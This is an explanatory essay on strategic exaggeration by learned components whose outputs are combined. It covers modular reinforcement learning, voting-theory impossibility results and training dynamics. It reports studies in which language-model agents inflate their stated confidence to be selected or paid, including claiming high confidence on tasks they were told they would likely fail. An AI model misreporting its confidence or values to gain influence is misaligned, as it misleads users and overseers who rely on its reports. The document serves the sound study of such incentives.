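# Strategic exaggeration by learned components whose outputs are combined

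## What it means for a learned component to exaggerate

Some AI systems choose actions by combining the estimates of several learned components. Each component reports on the available actions, and its report may be a set of numbers, a ranking or a bid. A fixed procedure, the combination rule, then turns all the reports into one action. This resembles a committee vote, in which a member who rates a favourite option far above its real worth, and the main rival far below, sometimes gets a better result than a member who rates both honestly. Similarly, a component strategically exaggerates when its report departs from its true values because the departure shifts the outcome in its favour.

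Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated rabbit on a grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. Two modules learn side by side by trial and error. FindFood receives a reward of 1.0 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 on every step when it does not. AvoidWolf receives −1.0 when the rabbit meets the wolf and 0.1 on every step when it does not. Neither module's reward is the same as the goal of the whole rabbit, which is to eat as much as possible while staying alive. Splitting the problem makes it easier to learn. On a five-by-five grid, the positions of rabbit, food and wolf make 15,625 situations, but each module has to deal with only 625.

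Each module learns a set of Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward if the system takes a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Simpkins and Isbell discount by a factor of 0.9 per step. If moving north leads to food on the third step, FindFood's Q-value for north is −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81, or 0.62, ignoring rewards after the meal. AvoidWolf has its own Q-value for north, which is low if the wolf is there. In the most common design, the combination rule adds the two Q-values for each possible move, and the rabbit makes the move with the largest sum. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general version, in which each subtask has its own set of Q-values and these are added centrally. Russell and Zimdars introduced this method in 2003 and called it Q-decomposition.

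Designers have built the same structure for other purposes. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with a separate learner for each bodily variable it had to keep in balance. The agent needed less experience than one with a single network and coped better with disturbances. In an ensemble, the components all learn the same task from different samples of experience. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) treats these components as voters, the actions as candidates and the Q-values as ballots, and shows that several well-known algorithms are then voting rules. More recent systems use whole language models as components. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which each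 model offers a candidate answer with a stated confidence, and a coordinator gives its limited attention to the most confident answers.

### Three components and three actions

In this example, a system with components A, B and C has to choose among actions x, y and z. The rule adds up the reports for each action and picks the action with the largest sum. The table gives each component's true values, followed by the sums that result from honest reports and from three kinds of misreport.

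| | x | y | z | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's true values | 10 | 6 | 0 | |
| B's true values | 0 | 7 | 8 | |
| C's true values | 2 | 7 | 9 | |
| Sum, all honest | 12 | 20 | 17 | y |
| Sum, A reports (40, 24, 0) | 42 | 38 | 17 | x |
| Sum, B reports (0, 0, 10) | 12 | 13 | 19 | z |
| Sum, A reports (10, 0, 0) | 12 | 14 | 17 | z |

With honest reports, y wins. No component ranks it first, but all three assign it a fairly high value. If A multiplies its report by 4, x wins instead, and A receives 10 rather than 6. The other two lose more than A gains, so the total true value of the chosen action falls from 20 to 12. The multiplier has to be larger than 3 for x to win, because at exactly 3, x and y tie at 32.

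An obvious precaution is to confine every report to the range from 0 to 10. This stops A from making x win. Even if A reports 10 for x and 0 for y, x totals only 12 and y still totals 14. The attempt also removes the 6 points that kept y ahead of z, so z wins, which is worth nothing to A. The cap does not stop B, which can still report (0, 0, 10). That report makes z win instead of y and raises B's own value from 7 to 8. Overstating z is not enough, because a report of (0, 7, 10) gives y a total of 20 and z a total of 19. B also has to understate y, the close rival. Exaggeration, as used here, therefore includes understatement, which an upper limit on reports does not prevent.

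B's success also depends on the other reports. If B misreports more mildly, with (0, 5, 10), z leads y by 19 to 18, but A could reverse this by raising its own number for y from 6 to 10. A cannot reverse the result of B's full exaggeration, because y can then reach at most 17, while z has 19 without any contribution from A. A component that can gain from misreporting may thus do better with a large distortion than with a small one.

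### Scale, error and strategy

Suppose A reports (40, 24, 0). Those numbers could have arisen in quite different ways, but the rule adds them to the other reports just the same.

Larger Q-values may reflect a choice by the designer. A programmer who gives A rewards four times as large will get Q-values four times as large, and (40, 24, 0) will then be A's true values. Humphrys, in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, compares two versions of a module for avoiding predators, one with a penalty of 10 for a visible predator and one with a penalty of 0.1. Both versions recommend the same actions, but the one with the large penalty wins far more of its contests with other modules. Humphrys deliberately uses the size of the penalty to set how much each module matters. Differences in scale become a fault when nobody has chosen them on purpose. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied AvoidWolf's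 rewards by 10, to imitate borrowing a module that another programmer wrote, and the rabbit that added the modules' Q-values settled at a lower score than before. AvoidWolf still reported its true Q-values, but they were in different units from those of the other modules.

The numbers may also be unintentional overestimates. Q-learning, a standard method for learning such values, overestimates for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, and each is estimated at 4 or 6 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but Q-learning updates earlier estimates using the larger of the two, which is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, for an average of 5.5. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) gives the general argument that each estimate is the true value plus some error, and taking the maximum favours positive errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double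 Q-learning* (2015) reported substantial overestimates when a neural network learned to play some Atari games, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) shows that researchers are still working on remedies. One remedy averages several sets of Q-values, which shrinks the bias in inverse proportion to the number of sets.

Modular systems add their own source of error, which involves no motive to exaggerate. A module that learns by Q-learning computes its values as if it will choose all the later actions. Other modules also influence those actions, so its estimates of future reward are too high. Russell and Zimdars called this the illusion of control. They corrected it by updating each module from the actions the whole system actually takes, a method known as Sarsa. Simpkins and Isbell point out that without this correction the summed values pull the system away from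 the best joint behaviour.

Inflation is strategic only when the report's effect on the outcome explains it. Zhou and colleagues use q for a component's private estimate of the probability that it is right, and r for the probability it reports. Miscalibration is a gap between q and the facts, while strategic misreporting is a gap between r and q, which can appear even when q is accurate. Strategic misreporting doesn't require a plan or an intention, because it could arise if training strengthens whichever reports have led to more reward for the component.

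An observer who sees only r often cannot tell error from strategy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the stated confidence of language-model agents consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods tested. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify that action rather than criticise it. That may be so, but ordinary overconfidence would produce the same curves. To separate the two, an experimenter has to hold the belief fixed and vary the reward for the report. Zhou and colleagues froze each model's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for the confidence again, once neutrally and once with a payoff for being selected. The payoff raised the reported confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, instead told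 a model its true chance of success on each task. The model, which earned a fee whenever a user handed it a task, claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. Miscalibration cannot explain that figure, because the model already knew its true chance of success.

### How different rules respond to an extreme report

The damage an extreme report does, whatever its cause, depends on the combination rule. The rule also affects the result when every report is honest. On the true values in the table, the sum rule picks y, a majority vote picks z (the favourite of both B and C), and a rule that chooses the option with the single highest value picks x, which A values at 10.

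When reports are summed, a component's influence grows in proportion to the size of its report. Without a cap, any component can force any action by reporting a large enough number, as A did with its factor of 4. How large the number must be depends on the other reports.

A rule that takes the single highest report ignores all the others, such as the values of 0 and 2 that B and C put on x in the example. C could win z by reporting 11, A could answer with 12, and without a cap they could keep outbidding each other indefinitely. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) gives a case in which the rule performs badly even with honest reports. One module values the first action at 1.1 and the second at 1, while the other module values them at 0 and 0.9. The rule picks the first action, which has a total value of 1.1, although the second has a total value of 1.9.

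Yet the rule did well in Humphrys's test on a simulated house robot that had to clean, watch strangers and put out fires. It scored 15.3 points per 100 steps, against 6.3 for a single learner with no modules and 8.6 for a hand-written program. An automated search had first tuned the size of each module's reward, and the modules couldn't change their numbers in order to win, so the test shows little about how the rule would stand up to exaggeration. A related rule in the same paper gives a hint. Under that rule, each module's bid grows with what it loses when the robot obeys another module, and the leading bid stays fixed until another overtakes it. Humphrys noticed that a bid that started unfairly high would never be challenged, and so started all the bids at zero or below.

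Some systems multiply probabilities instead. Each component assigns a probability to every action, and the rule multiplies these together and rescales the results to add up to one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with two outcomes and equal weights, in which the rule takes the geometric mean. One forecaster reports (0.001, 0.999), the other (0.5, 0.5), and the combined forecast is about (0.03, 0.97). A plain average would give about (0.25, 0.75). If the first forecaster now lowers 0.001 to one in a million, the average hardly changes, but the geometric version drops to about 0.001. A probability close to zero therefore works as a veto, and an exaggerating component would exploit this. The same sensitivity can be a merit when forecasters are honest, since the one who rules something out may know something that the others do not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*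 (2024) notes that the multiplicative method typically does better than averaging on real data.

In the three-component example, let each component convert its values to probabilities with the usual softmax formula, which weights every action by e raised to its value. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product of the probabilities ranks the actions as the sum of the values did. With honest reports, the combined probability of y is 95%. B's honest probability for y is 27%. If B cuts it to 0.1% and moves the difference to z, the combined probability of z rises from 5% to 94%. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) observe in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that most neural classifiers also end in a softmax, so adding the raw scores of several parts just before that step amounts to multiplying their probabilities. Averaging probabilities,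 by contrast, gives no component a veto. Lee and colleagues liken it to a random dictatorship, which picks one component at random and follows it. With three equally weighted components, none can move the probability of any action by more than about 33 percentage points.

### When exaggeration pays

A learned component benefits from exaggerating only if it has its own reward, which is higher under some actions than under others, and controls a report that can change the outcome. It must also lose nothing by reporting falsely, or at least less than it gains. Five views of what to do about exaggeration differ mainly in which of these conditions their proponents dispute or try to remove.

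Not every component has a reward of its own. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), four controllers named stabilize, avoid, approach and explore each propose a movement and send a priority, and a formula turns the priorities into weights. Training uses a total loss for the network, so the avoid controller cannot gain at the expense of the approach controller, even though the design seems to invite inflated priorities. The view that components trained to predict have no motive to exaggerate rests on a similar point about ensembles. If training scores a member on accuracy alone, its score does not depend on how much it influences the combined output.

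FindFood and AvoidWolf do have rewards of their own, so for them the same view has to rest on their lack of control over what they report. A Q-learning module moves its estimate for an action towards the reward that followed, plus the discounted value of the best next action. The formula has no term for whether the module's report prevailed. A component has more control if it can learn what to report separately from learning what is true, and so does a language model that reads the selection rule in its instructions. The view that each component should get equal weight accepts that some components have this control, and limits it by rescaling all reports to a common spread. A component then gains nothing by multiplying its reports by 4, although it can still change the relative sizes of its numbers.

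Whether a report can change the outcome depends on the rule and on what the others report, as in the case of A under the cap. Those who think the rule should make overstatement useless focus on this point. For example, if the reports are positions on a single line and the rule takes the median, a wildly high report has no more effect than one slightly above the middle. Results in voting theory limit what such rules can achieve when there are three or more actions.

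A small penalty for inaccuracy is often too weak to deter exaggeration, as Zhou and colleagues explain. Suppose the penalty is a weight η times the square of the misstatement d, and selection brings a fixed benefit b. A component then gains by overstating just enough to be selected whenever b is greater than ηd². With η equal to 1, an overstatement of 0.1 incurs a penalty of only 0.01, and for a component just below the cutoff the penalty is close to zero, whatever the weight. Those who think components should be charged for influence propose a charge based on how far a report changes the decision.

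Reputation can also discourage exaggeration, but less reliably than one might hope. Arghal and colleagues analyse a two-round game between a user and an agent that may or may not be honest, and prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident one would look like bad luck, so the agent could bluff without damaging its reputation for honesty. Those who think components should be judged by results try to supply the missing penalty by scoring reports against what happens afterwards. In one version, which Simpkins and Isbell built for their rabbit, an arbiter with its own reward learns which module to follow in which situation. It ignores the size of the modules' Q-values, so inflating them would no longer help one module override the other.

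## What the voting theorems rule out

Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if each voter does at least as well by reporting honestly as by reporting anything else, whatever the others report. Under a combination rule with this property, a component would never gain by exaggerating. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

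The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return a single winner. It assumes that at least three options can each win under some set of rankings, that a voter may hold any ranking, and that the rankings determine the winner without chance. Under these assumptions, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Under any other rule, there is at least one situation in which some voter gains by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not establish how common such situations are or how much the voter gains.

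### A manipulation and a proof

The Borda count gives options points by rank. With four options, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. If we add a fourth action, w, to the earlier example, worth −1 to component A, 1 to B and 3 to C, then A ranks the actions x, y, z, w, while B and C rank them z, y, w, x.

| | x | y | z | w | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
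| All rank honestly | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | z |
| A reports y, x, w, z | 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | y |
| A does so, and B reports z, w, x, y | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | z |

By moving y to the top of its ranking and z to the bottom, A gets an action worth 6 to it instead of one worth 0. The total true value also rises from 17 to 20, so a misreport sometimes corrects a poor choice by the rule. B can undo the change by moving y to the bottom of its own ranking. A's best report therefore depends on what B reports, whereas under a strategyproof rule no component would need to predict the others' reports.

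No other way of awarding points avoids the problem. The reason is easiest to see with two components, A and B, that are never indifferent between two actions. The argument follows a proof by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. Suppose that a rule is strategyproof and that at least three actions can win. For any fixed report from A, B's menu is the set of actions that B can bring about by varying its own report. The rule must choose B's favourite action on this menu, since otherwise B would gain by sending a report that produces it. The same holds for A's menu when B's report is fixed.

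A's top-ranked action, x, is always on B's menu. Some pair of reports makes x win, so when B sends its report from that pair, x is on A's menu, and A gets x by ranking it first. The rest of A's ranking has no effect on B's menu. Suppose two rankings with x on top gave B different menus, with z available only under the first ranking. If B ranked z first and x second, it would get z against A's first ranking and x against the second. A would then always send the second, whatever its true order below x.

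B's menu also has to be either x alone or every action that can win, because a menu of intermediate size would give A a reason to lie. Suppose the menu contained x and y but not z. Let A rank x first, then z, then y, and let B rank z first and y second. B would choose y. If A had falsely ranked z first, z would have been on B's menu and B would have chosen it, which A prefers to y.

The last possibility is that B's menu contains only x when A ranks x first, but contains everything when A ranks y first. If A ranks y first, x second and z third, and B ranks z first, then reporting honestly gives A its third choice, while falsely ranking x first gives A its second. This incentive to misreport rules out the last possibility, so either B's menu always contains only A's favourite, which makes A the dictator, or it always contains everything, which makes B the dictator. An induction extends the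 result to more components.

The last two steps both use a third action and particular rankings that A and B must be free to hold. The proof fails with only two actions, as it should, because some rules are then strategyproof and have no dictator. Two examples are "choose x if either component wants it" and ordinary majority vote.

### Why numbers are no escape

The systems described above mostly combine numbers, which Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not. Gibbard's theorem applies to any procedure in which each participant sends a message, such as a ranking, a list of Q-values or a bid, and the messages together determine the outcome. A dominant strategy is a message that is at least as good for a participant as any other, whatever the rest send. Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and no single participant can force whichever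 outcome it likes, then some participant, with some preferences, has no dominant strategy.

The earlier theorem about rankings extends easily to other messages. Suppose that under some number-based rule, every component had a dominant report for each ranking it might hold. A designer could then ask the components only for their rankings, look up the dominant report for each ranking and submit it on the component's behalf. A component could not gain by giving a false ranking, because the designer would then submit a report that is no better for it than its dominant one. This new rule would therefore be strategyproof. By the earlier theorem it would have a dictator, and so would the original number-based rule. The standard statement assumes that each participant has finitely many possible messages, which holds for numbers stored on a computer.

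Reporting numerical values doesn't help, because when the rule picks one action for certain, a component's interests depend only on how it ranks the actions. Components with true values of (10, 6, 0) and (10, 1, 0) would welcome the same changes of outcome. The sum rule uses the difference between 6 and 1 to find the best compromise, but the component has no incentive to report that difference accurately.

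Even yes-or-no reports leave room for strategy. Suppose that each component approves or rejects each action, the action with the most approvals wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Component A ranks x first, y second and z third. If one other component approves only y and another approves x and y, A gets x by approving x alone. If one approves only z and the other approves y and z, approving x alone lets z win, whereas approving x and y makes y win. Neither of A's reports is false, since both approve the actions it ranks highest, but whether A does better by also approving y depends on what the others report.

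The theorem also applies when the message is a course of behaviour. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) apply it to a robot that watches several people, infers what each wants and then acts for the group. When the people care much more about the robot's later behaviour than about their own demonstrations, the only deterministic methods that give everyone a dominant strategy either obey one person or limit the robot to two courses of action.

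### Rules that use chance

Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule for converting rankings into probabilities is a lottery over rules that are each either unilateral, meaning that they respond to only one component, or duple, meaning that only two actions can win.

A coin toss can combine the two rules. On heads, the system picks a component at random and takes the action it ranks highest. On tails, the system draws two actions at random and holds a majority vote between them. No component can influence the toss or the draws, and honest reporting is its best strategy under either rule. With the original three actions, the system chooses z with probability two thirds and x and y with probability one sixth each, so it rarely chooses y, the action with the highest total value.

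A duple rule can fail to pick x even when every component ranks x first, because it may draw y and z instead. Requiring unanimity, meaning that an action every component ranks first must win, therefore rules out duple rules and leaves only random dictatorship. In the example, random dictatorship picks x with probability one third and z with probability two thirds, so it never picks y. All three components would prefer y, which would give A, B and C 6, 7 and 7, compared with the 3.3, 5.3 and 6.7 they can expect under random dictatorship.

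When a rule can choose by lottery, the sizes of a component's values affect which outcome it prefers. A component with true values of (10, 6, 0) prefers y for certain to an even chance of x or z, while one with (10, 4, 0) prefers the gamble. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that if components report numerical values and judge lotteries by expected value, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are again random dictatorships, which use only the favourite from a report. A rule that doesn't have to respect unanimity can use the numbers and still be strategyproof. For example, a rule could let A choose between y for certain and the even gamble, which makes the outcome depend on how highly A values y but ignores B and C.

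The randomness in reinforcement learning does not protect against misreporting. Simpkins and Isbell's simulated rabbit moved at random 40% of the time at the start of training, and less often as training went on. On its other moves it followed the modules' reports, so a misreport that benefits a module under the sum rule still benefits it on those moves.

### What the assumptions mean for learned components

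In the summing design that Russell and Zimdars describe in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the modules correspond to the theorems' voters, their Q-values to ballots and the actions to outcomes. The match is imperfect, because a standard Q-learning module, unlike a voter, cannot choose what to report. The theorems establish that some misreport would benefit some component in some situation, but not that training would ever lead the component to make it.

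What counts as an outcome depends on how far ahead the components look. The rabbit has four moves, so even a single decision has more than two outcomes. Majority vote may not be safe even for a system with two moves, because a vote that sends it left now also affects which choices it meets later. Two such steps in a row allow four courses of action. For a component that learns long-run values, the outcome is the whole policy, which is the plan of what to do in every situation. With four moves and 15,625 situations, the rabbit has 4 to the power of 15,625 policies in which it never randomises. A designer can therefore seldom rely on the exception for two outcomes.

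The assumption that any preferences are possible holds when the designer can't say in advance how a component will order the actions, and it is almost unavoidable in a system built to accept modules from other programmers. A designer who knows more can drop it. If the actions are points on a line and each component likes them less the further they are from its favourite point, the rule can take the median of the favourites. But the restriction on preferences has to be strong. Suppose the system sets both a speed and a steering angle, and each component's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal combination. Taking the two medians separately is strategyproof as long as a component's best angle never depends on the speed. The economists Border and Jordan showed that if the components' preferences may include even a slight dependence, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity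 is a dictatorship.

Payments work by restricting preferences too. In a learned system, a payment is a deduction from a component's reward during training. If the outcome includes the deduction as well as the action, a component can no longer have arbitrary preferences over outcomes, because every component prefers a smaller deduction to a larger one. This makes it possible to deduct reward from components for their influence, but it only works if training responds to the reward after the deduction.

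A designer can also accept a dictator. If AvoidWolf always decides, and FindFood decides only between moves that AvoidWolf values equally, neither module can gain by misreporting. Systems that give subtasks a strict order of priority come close to this. The drawback is that the system will give up any amount of food for a tiny gain in safety. An arbiter that chooses which module to follow is a less obvious dictator, whose reward represents the goal of the whole system.

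Giving every component equal weight drops none of the theorems' assumptions. B's report of (0, 0, 10) still makes z win after the rule rescales every report to run from 0 to 1. Proponents of equal weight therefore have to accept some manipulation and argue that rescaling keeps its effects small.

### Arrow's theorem and modular reinforcement learning

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem often appears alongside these results, but it addresses a different problem. Arrow took the voters' rankings as given and asked whether a procedure could always turn them into one consistent collective ranking. Majority voting can fail to do this even when everyone reports honestly. If A ranks x, y, z; B ranks y, z, x; and C ranks z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

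Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure can always produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting four conditions. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any set of individual rankings, places one option above another when every voter does, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (the collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two), and has no dictator. Gibbard and Satterthwaite both derived their results from Arrow's by showing that a strategyproof rule would yield a collective ranking that meets the first three conditions, and hence has a dictator.

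Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied this kind of reasoning to modular reinforcement learning in 2006. They argued that many algorithms treat the modules as if they shared one goal, whereas in real problems their goals often conflict. They gave an impossibility result for such problems. As Simpkins and Isbell present it, no rule for choosing among three or more actions can at once handle every possible set of modules, respect unanimity, satisfy independence, be unaffected by changes of scale in any module's Q-values and avoid a dictator. Bhat and colleagues proposed making a special module a "benevolent dictator", but left open how it should decide.

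This result concerns what the rule can do when components report their numbers honestly. If a designer can guarantee that all the rewards are in the same units, the rule no longer needs to ignore changes of scale. The sum rule then meets the other four conditions, and *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows that with Sarsa it also leads to the best policy for the summed rewards. However, using the same units does not stop a component from exaggerating.

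Simpkins and Isbell blur this distinction when they add that independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents a module from swaying the choice by reporting its preferences dishonestly. As they word it, independence requires that a module's own preferences not change when another action becomes available. Any module with fixed Q-values meets that requirement, whether or not it reports them truthfully.

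The remark is nearly right for rankings if it is read as Arrow's independence condition on the rule. In the Borda example, A placed w above z to take a point away from z, and independence would make that useless. Suppose also that the rule never lowers an action because a component has raised it. If the rule picks z and A prefers y, only the order of y and z in A's report affects how the rule ranks the two, and A's honest report already puts y first, so A can't get y chosen by changing its report. But by Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship could meet both conditions and respect unanimity.

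The remark fails when components report numbers. The sum rule satisfies independence, because the comparison between y and z uses only the numbers that components report for y and z. Yet B changed the result from y to z by reporting (0, 0, 10) instead of (0, 7, 8). B still ranked z above y but widened the gap between them from 1 to 10. Independence prevents a component from changing the result between two actions by changing its report on a third, but it doesn't prevent the component from exaggerating the gap between the two.

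### Combining whole policies

If the real outcomes are policies, it would be useful to know whether the theorems carry over to rules that combine policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) look for one policy to serve several agents that share an environment but have different reward functions. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each state-action pair. The possible policies then form a solid shape in many dimensions, and an agent's ranking of a policy depends on the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies the agent likes less. This makes rules such as the Borda count usable even though there are infinitely many policies.

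Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a result like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds in this setting. A word-for-word equivalent would be false, because their policies may involve chance. A system that picks an agent at random and follows its ideal policy gives no agent a reason to misreport, and it has no fixed dictator. The conjecture is more plausible for rules that are also Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy other than the one chosen would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Alamdari and colleagues seek this property in all their rules.

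One case of that version follows from Hylland's theorem. In an environment with a single state and at least three actions, a policy is a lottery over the actions, and agents judge it by expected value. The only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are then random dictatorships. Unless one agent is chosen with certainty, such a rule sometimes fails to be Pareto optimal, as when A, B and C would all have preferred y, so requiring Pareto optimality leaves only a fixed dictator. With many states, the set of policies has a more complicated shape, and this argument is no longer enough to prove the result.

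Alamdari and colleagues also doubt that manipulation would be easy in practice if the system infers each agent's rewards from its behaviour. An agent would have to behave so that the inferred rewards give a particular ranking of policies, and that ranking would have to produce a result the agent prefers once combined with the other agents' rankings. Each of these steps is uncertain.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up to the workshop paper of the same name, had already found a common method for which those steps are easy. The method pools all the demonstrations and looks for a policy whose average features, such as the share of time spent on a task, match theirs. Suppose three people show a robot how much of its time to spend cleaning. Two of them demonstrate 20% and 40%, and the third wants 60%. If the third person honestly demonstrates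 60%, the average is 40%. Raising the average to 60% would require a demonstration of 120%, so the third person does best by demonstrating 100%, which gives about 53%. In general, the ideal false demonstration is the number of people times one's own target, minus the sum of the others' demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues showed that finding the closest feasible behaviour is a least-squares problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

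That weakens the argument from difficulty but does not refute it. The calculation assumes that the manipulator knows the others' demonstrations and how the environment works, and the volume-based rules of Alamdari and colleagues do not simply average features. But a crude exaggeration may succeed without any calculation. Fickinger and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme messages.

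Misleading behaviour isn't always beneficial, even when it is easy to compute. In the earlier workshop paper, a simulated person on a five-by-six grid did best with an honest demonstration when the other person's tastes overlapped with its own, and with a misleading one when they did not. A false demonstration also loses the demonstrator some reward if its immediate results count, and the theorems don't include this loss. Fickinger and colleagues model it by giving the reward from the demonstration a weight β. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, honesty is always best if β is greater than M, because a lie loses at least β and gains at most M. Smaller weights also reduce manipulation. In a three-person vote on three options, where the option with the most first choices wins and ties are broken at random, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from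 a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1.

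## The view that components trained to predict have no motive to exaggerate

The voting theorems show that some component would benefit from some false report. Those who hold this view reply that most learned components have no way of arriving at that report. Training fits each report to the rewards that followed, so an overstatement counts as an error and later updates reduce it. Unlike a strategic vote, the report is not chosen for its effect on the decision.

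Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, argue that artificial systems do not need auctions and other devices that encourage honesty. Economists need these devices because people have their own preferences, whereas the designer of an artificial system chooses each component's reward. If that reward favors misleading outputs, the designer can change it.

Both arguments depend on what the training updates increase or reduce. Given the same true values, a component can learn to report them accurately or to exaggerate them greatly, depending on whether its updates reduce its error or raise its own reward.

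### Training for accuracy

Let Q be the true value of an action to a component, and r the component's report. When the system takes the action, the component observes a return that equals Q on average. Regression, the standard way of fitting predictions to data, reduces the squared difference between the report and the return. On average, each update changes the report by α(Q − r), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The change is negative when r is too high, positive when it is too low, and zero when r equals Q.

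Suppose that in the running example A starts with the inflated report (40, 24, 0), while B and C report their true values. The system picks x, and A receives 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's report for x falls from 40 to 37, then to 34.3 after the system picks x again. A's report for y falls in the same way whenever the system picks y. Eventually A's report for y approaches its true value of 6, and the system settles on y, with a sum of about 20. A's report for x can remain as high as 18 because the system has stopped picking x, but an overstatement of that size no longer affects the decision.

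Understatement is harder to correct. Suppose B starts with (0, 0, 10), the report that makes z win. Its number for z soon falls to the true value of 8, but z still leads y by 17 to 13. Because the system never takes y, B's number for y stays at 0 instead of rising to the true value of 7, and the system keeps getting 17 instead of 20.

Occasional random actions solve this. If the system sometimes tries y, B's report for y rises towards 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, it passes 4 on the ninth try, which is enough for the system to choose y. The claim that data will correct a false report therefore depends on the system continuing to try actions its components rate poorly.

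### Training on the component's own reward

Now suppose training adjusts A's reports to increase A's reward. The calculation is simplest if the system chooses action a with probability p(a) proportional to exp(βS(a)), where S(a) is the sum of the reports for a and β sets how strongly the system favours larger sums. A's average reward, V, is then the sum of p(a)Q(a) over all actions.

If A raises its report for action a by a small amount ε, the probability of a rises by βp(a)(1 − p(a))ε. The probability of each other action b falls by βp(a)p(b)ε. Multiplying these changes by A's true values and adding them up gives the gradient, which is the rate at which A's average reward rises with its report for a:

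βp(a)(Q(a) − V)

The report r affects this formula only through the probabilities, so no term penalises r for differing from Q. If an action is worth more to A than the current average, A gains by raising its report for that action, however high the report already is. The next table shows this for β = 0.1, starting from honest reports.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of honest reports | 12 | 20 | 17 |
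| Probability | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| A's true value | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| True value minus A's average of 4.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | −4.8 |
| Average change under regression | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of A's own reward | +0.11 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

Regression would not change these reports. Training on A's own reward raises its reports for x and y and lowers its report for z. The three gradients always add up to zero, so A's reports still total 16 as they spread apart. If B and C don't change their reports, x becomes more likely and A's average reward rises. Once that average exceeds 6, the value of y to A, A's report for y starts to fall too. The report for x keeps rising, but more and more slowly, as the probability of x approaches 1. A ends up overstating its favourite and understating the compromise, although nobody programmed it to do either.

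The result is less harmful if all three components learn in this way at the same speed. Their gradients for y are +0.06, +0.05 and +0.02, while those for x are +0.11, −0.12 and −0.10. Summing the formula over the components gives βp(a) times the difference between the total value of a and the average total value, which is the gradient a single learner rewarded with the total would follow. The exaggerations therefore offset one another, and the system moves towards y, the best action overall, although the individual reports drift from the true values.

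This balance depends on how fast the components learn. If A learns four times as fast as the others, the system behaves as if A's values counted four times, and x wins with a weighted total of 42 against 38. The threshold is a factor of 3, as it was when A simply multiplied its report. A higher learning rate for A and larger rewards for A have the same effect. The balance also requires components to follow their gradients in small steps, because a component that could work out its best report would do better to choose it directly.

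A designer can combine the two kinds of training. If a term for accuracy pulls A's reports towards the truth with weight λ, the reports settle where that pull equals the gradient, and A overstates by βp(a)(Q(a) − V)/λ. With λ equal to 1, A would overstate x by only about 0.1, and y would remain the most likely action. The overstatement never disappears, and it grows as λ shrinks.

### Accurate answers about the wrong future

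Accuracy is of little use if a component predicts the wrong quantity. This can happen in Q-decomposition, Russell and Zimdars's method of adding up modules' Q-values. Each module sends a value for every action instead of recommending one, so the system can find a compromise that no module would have recommended. But the sum is meaningful only if all the values assume the same future behavior by the system.

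A Q-learning module updates its values as if it will choose the next action itself, while a Sarsa module uses the action the system actually takes. Either way, the module moves its value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of that next action. Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the items used in the update.

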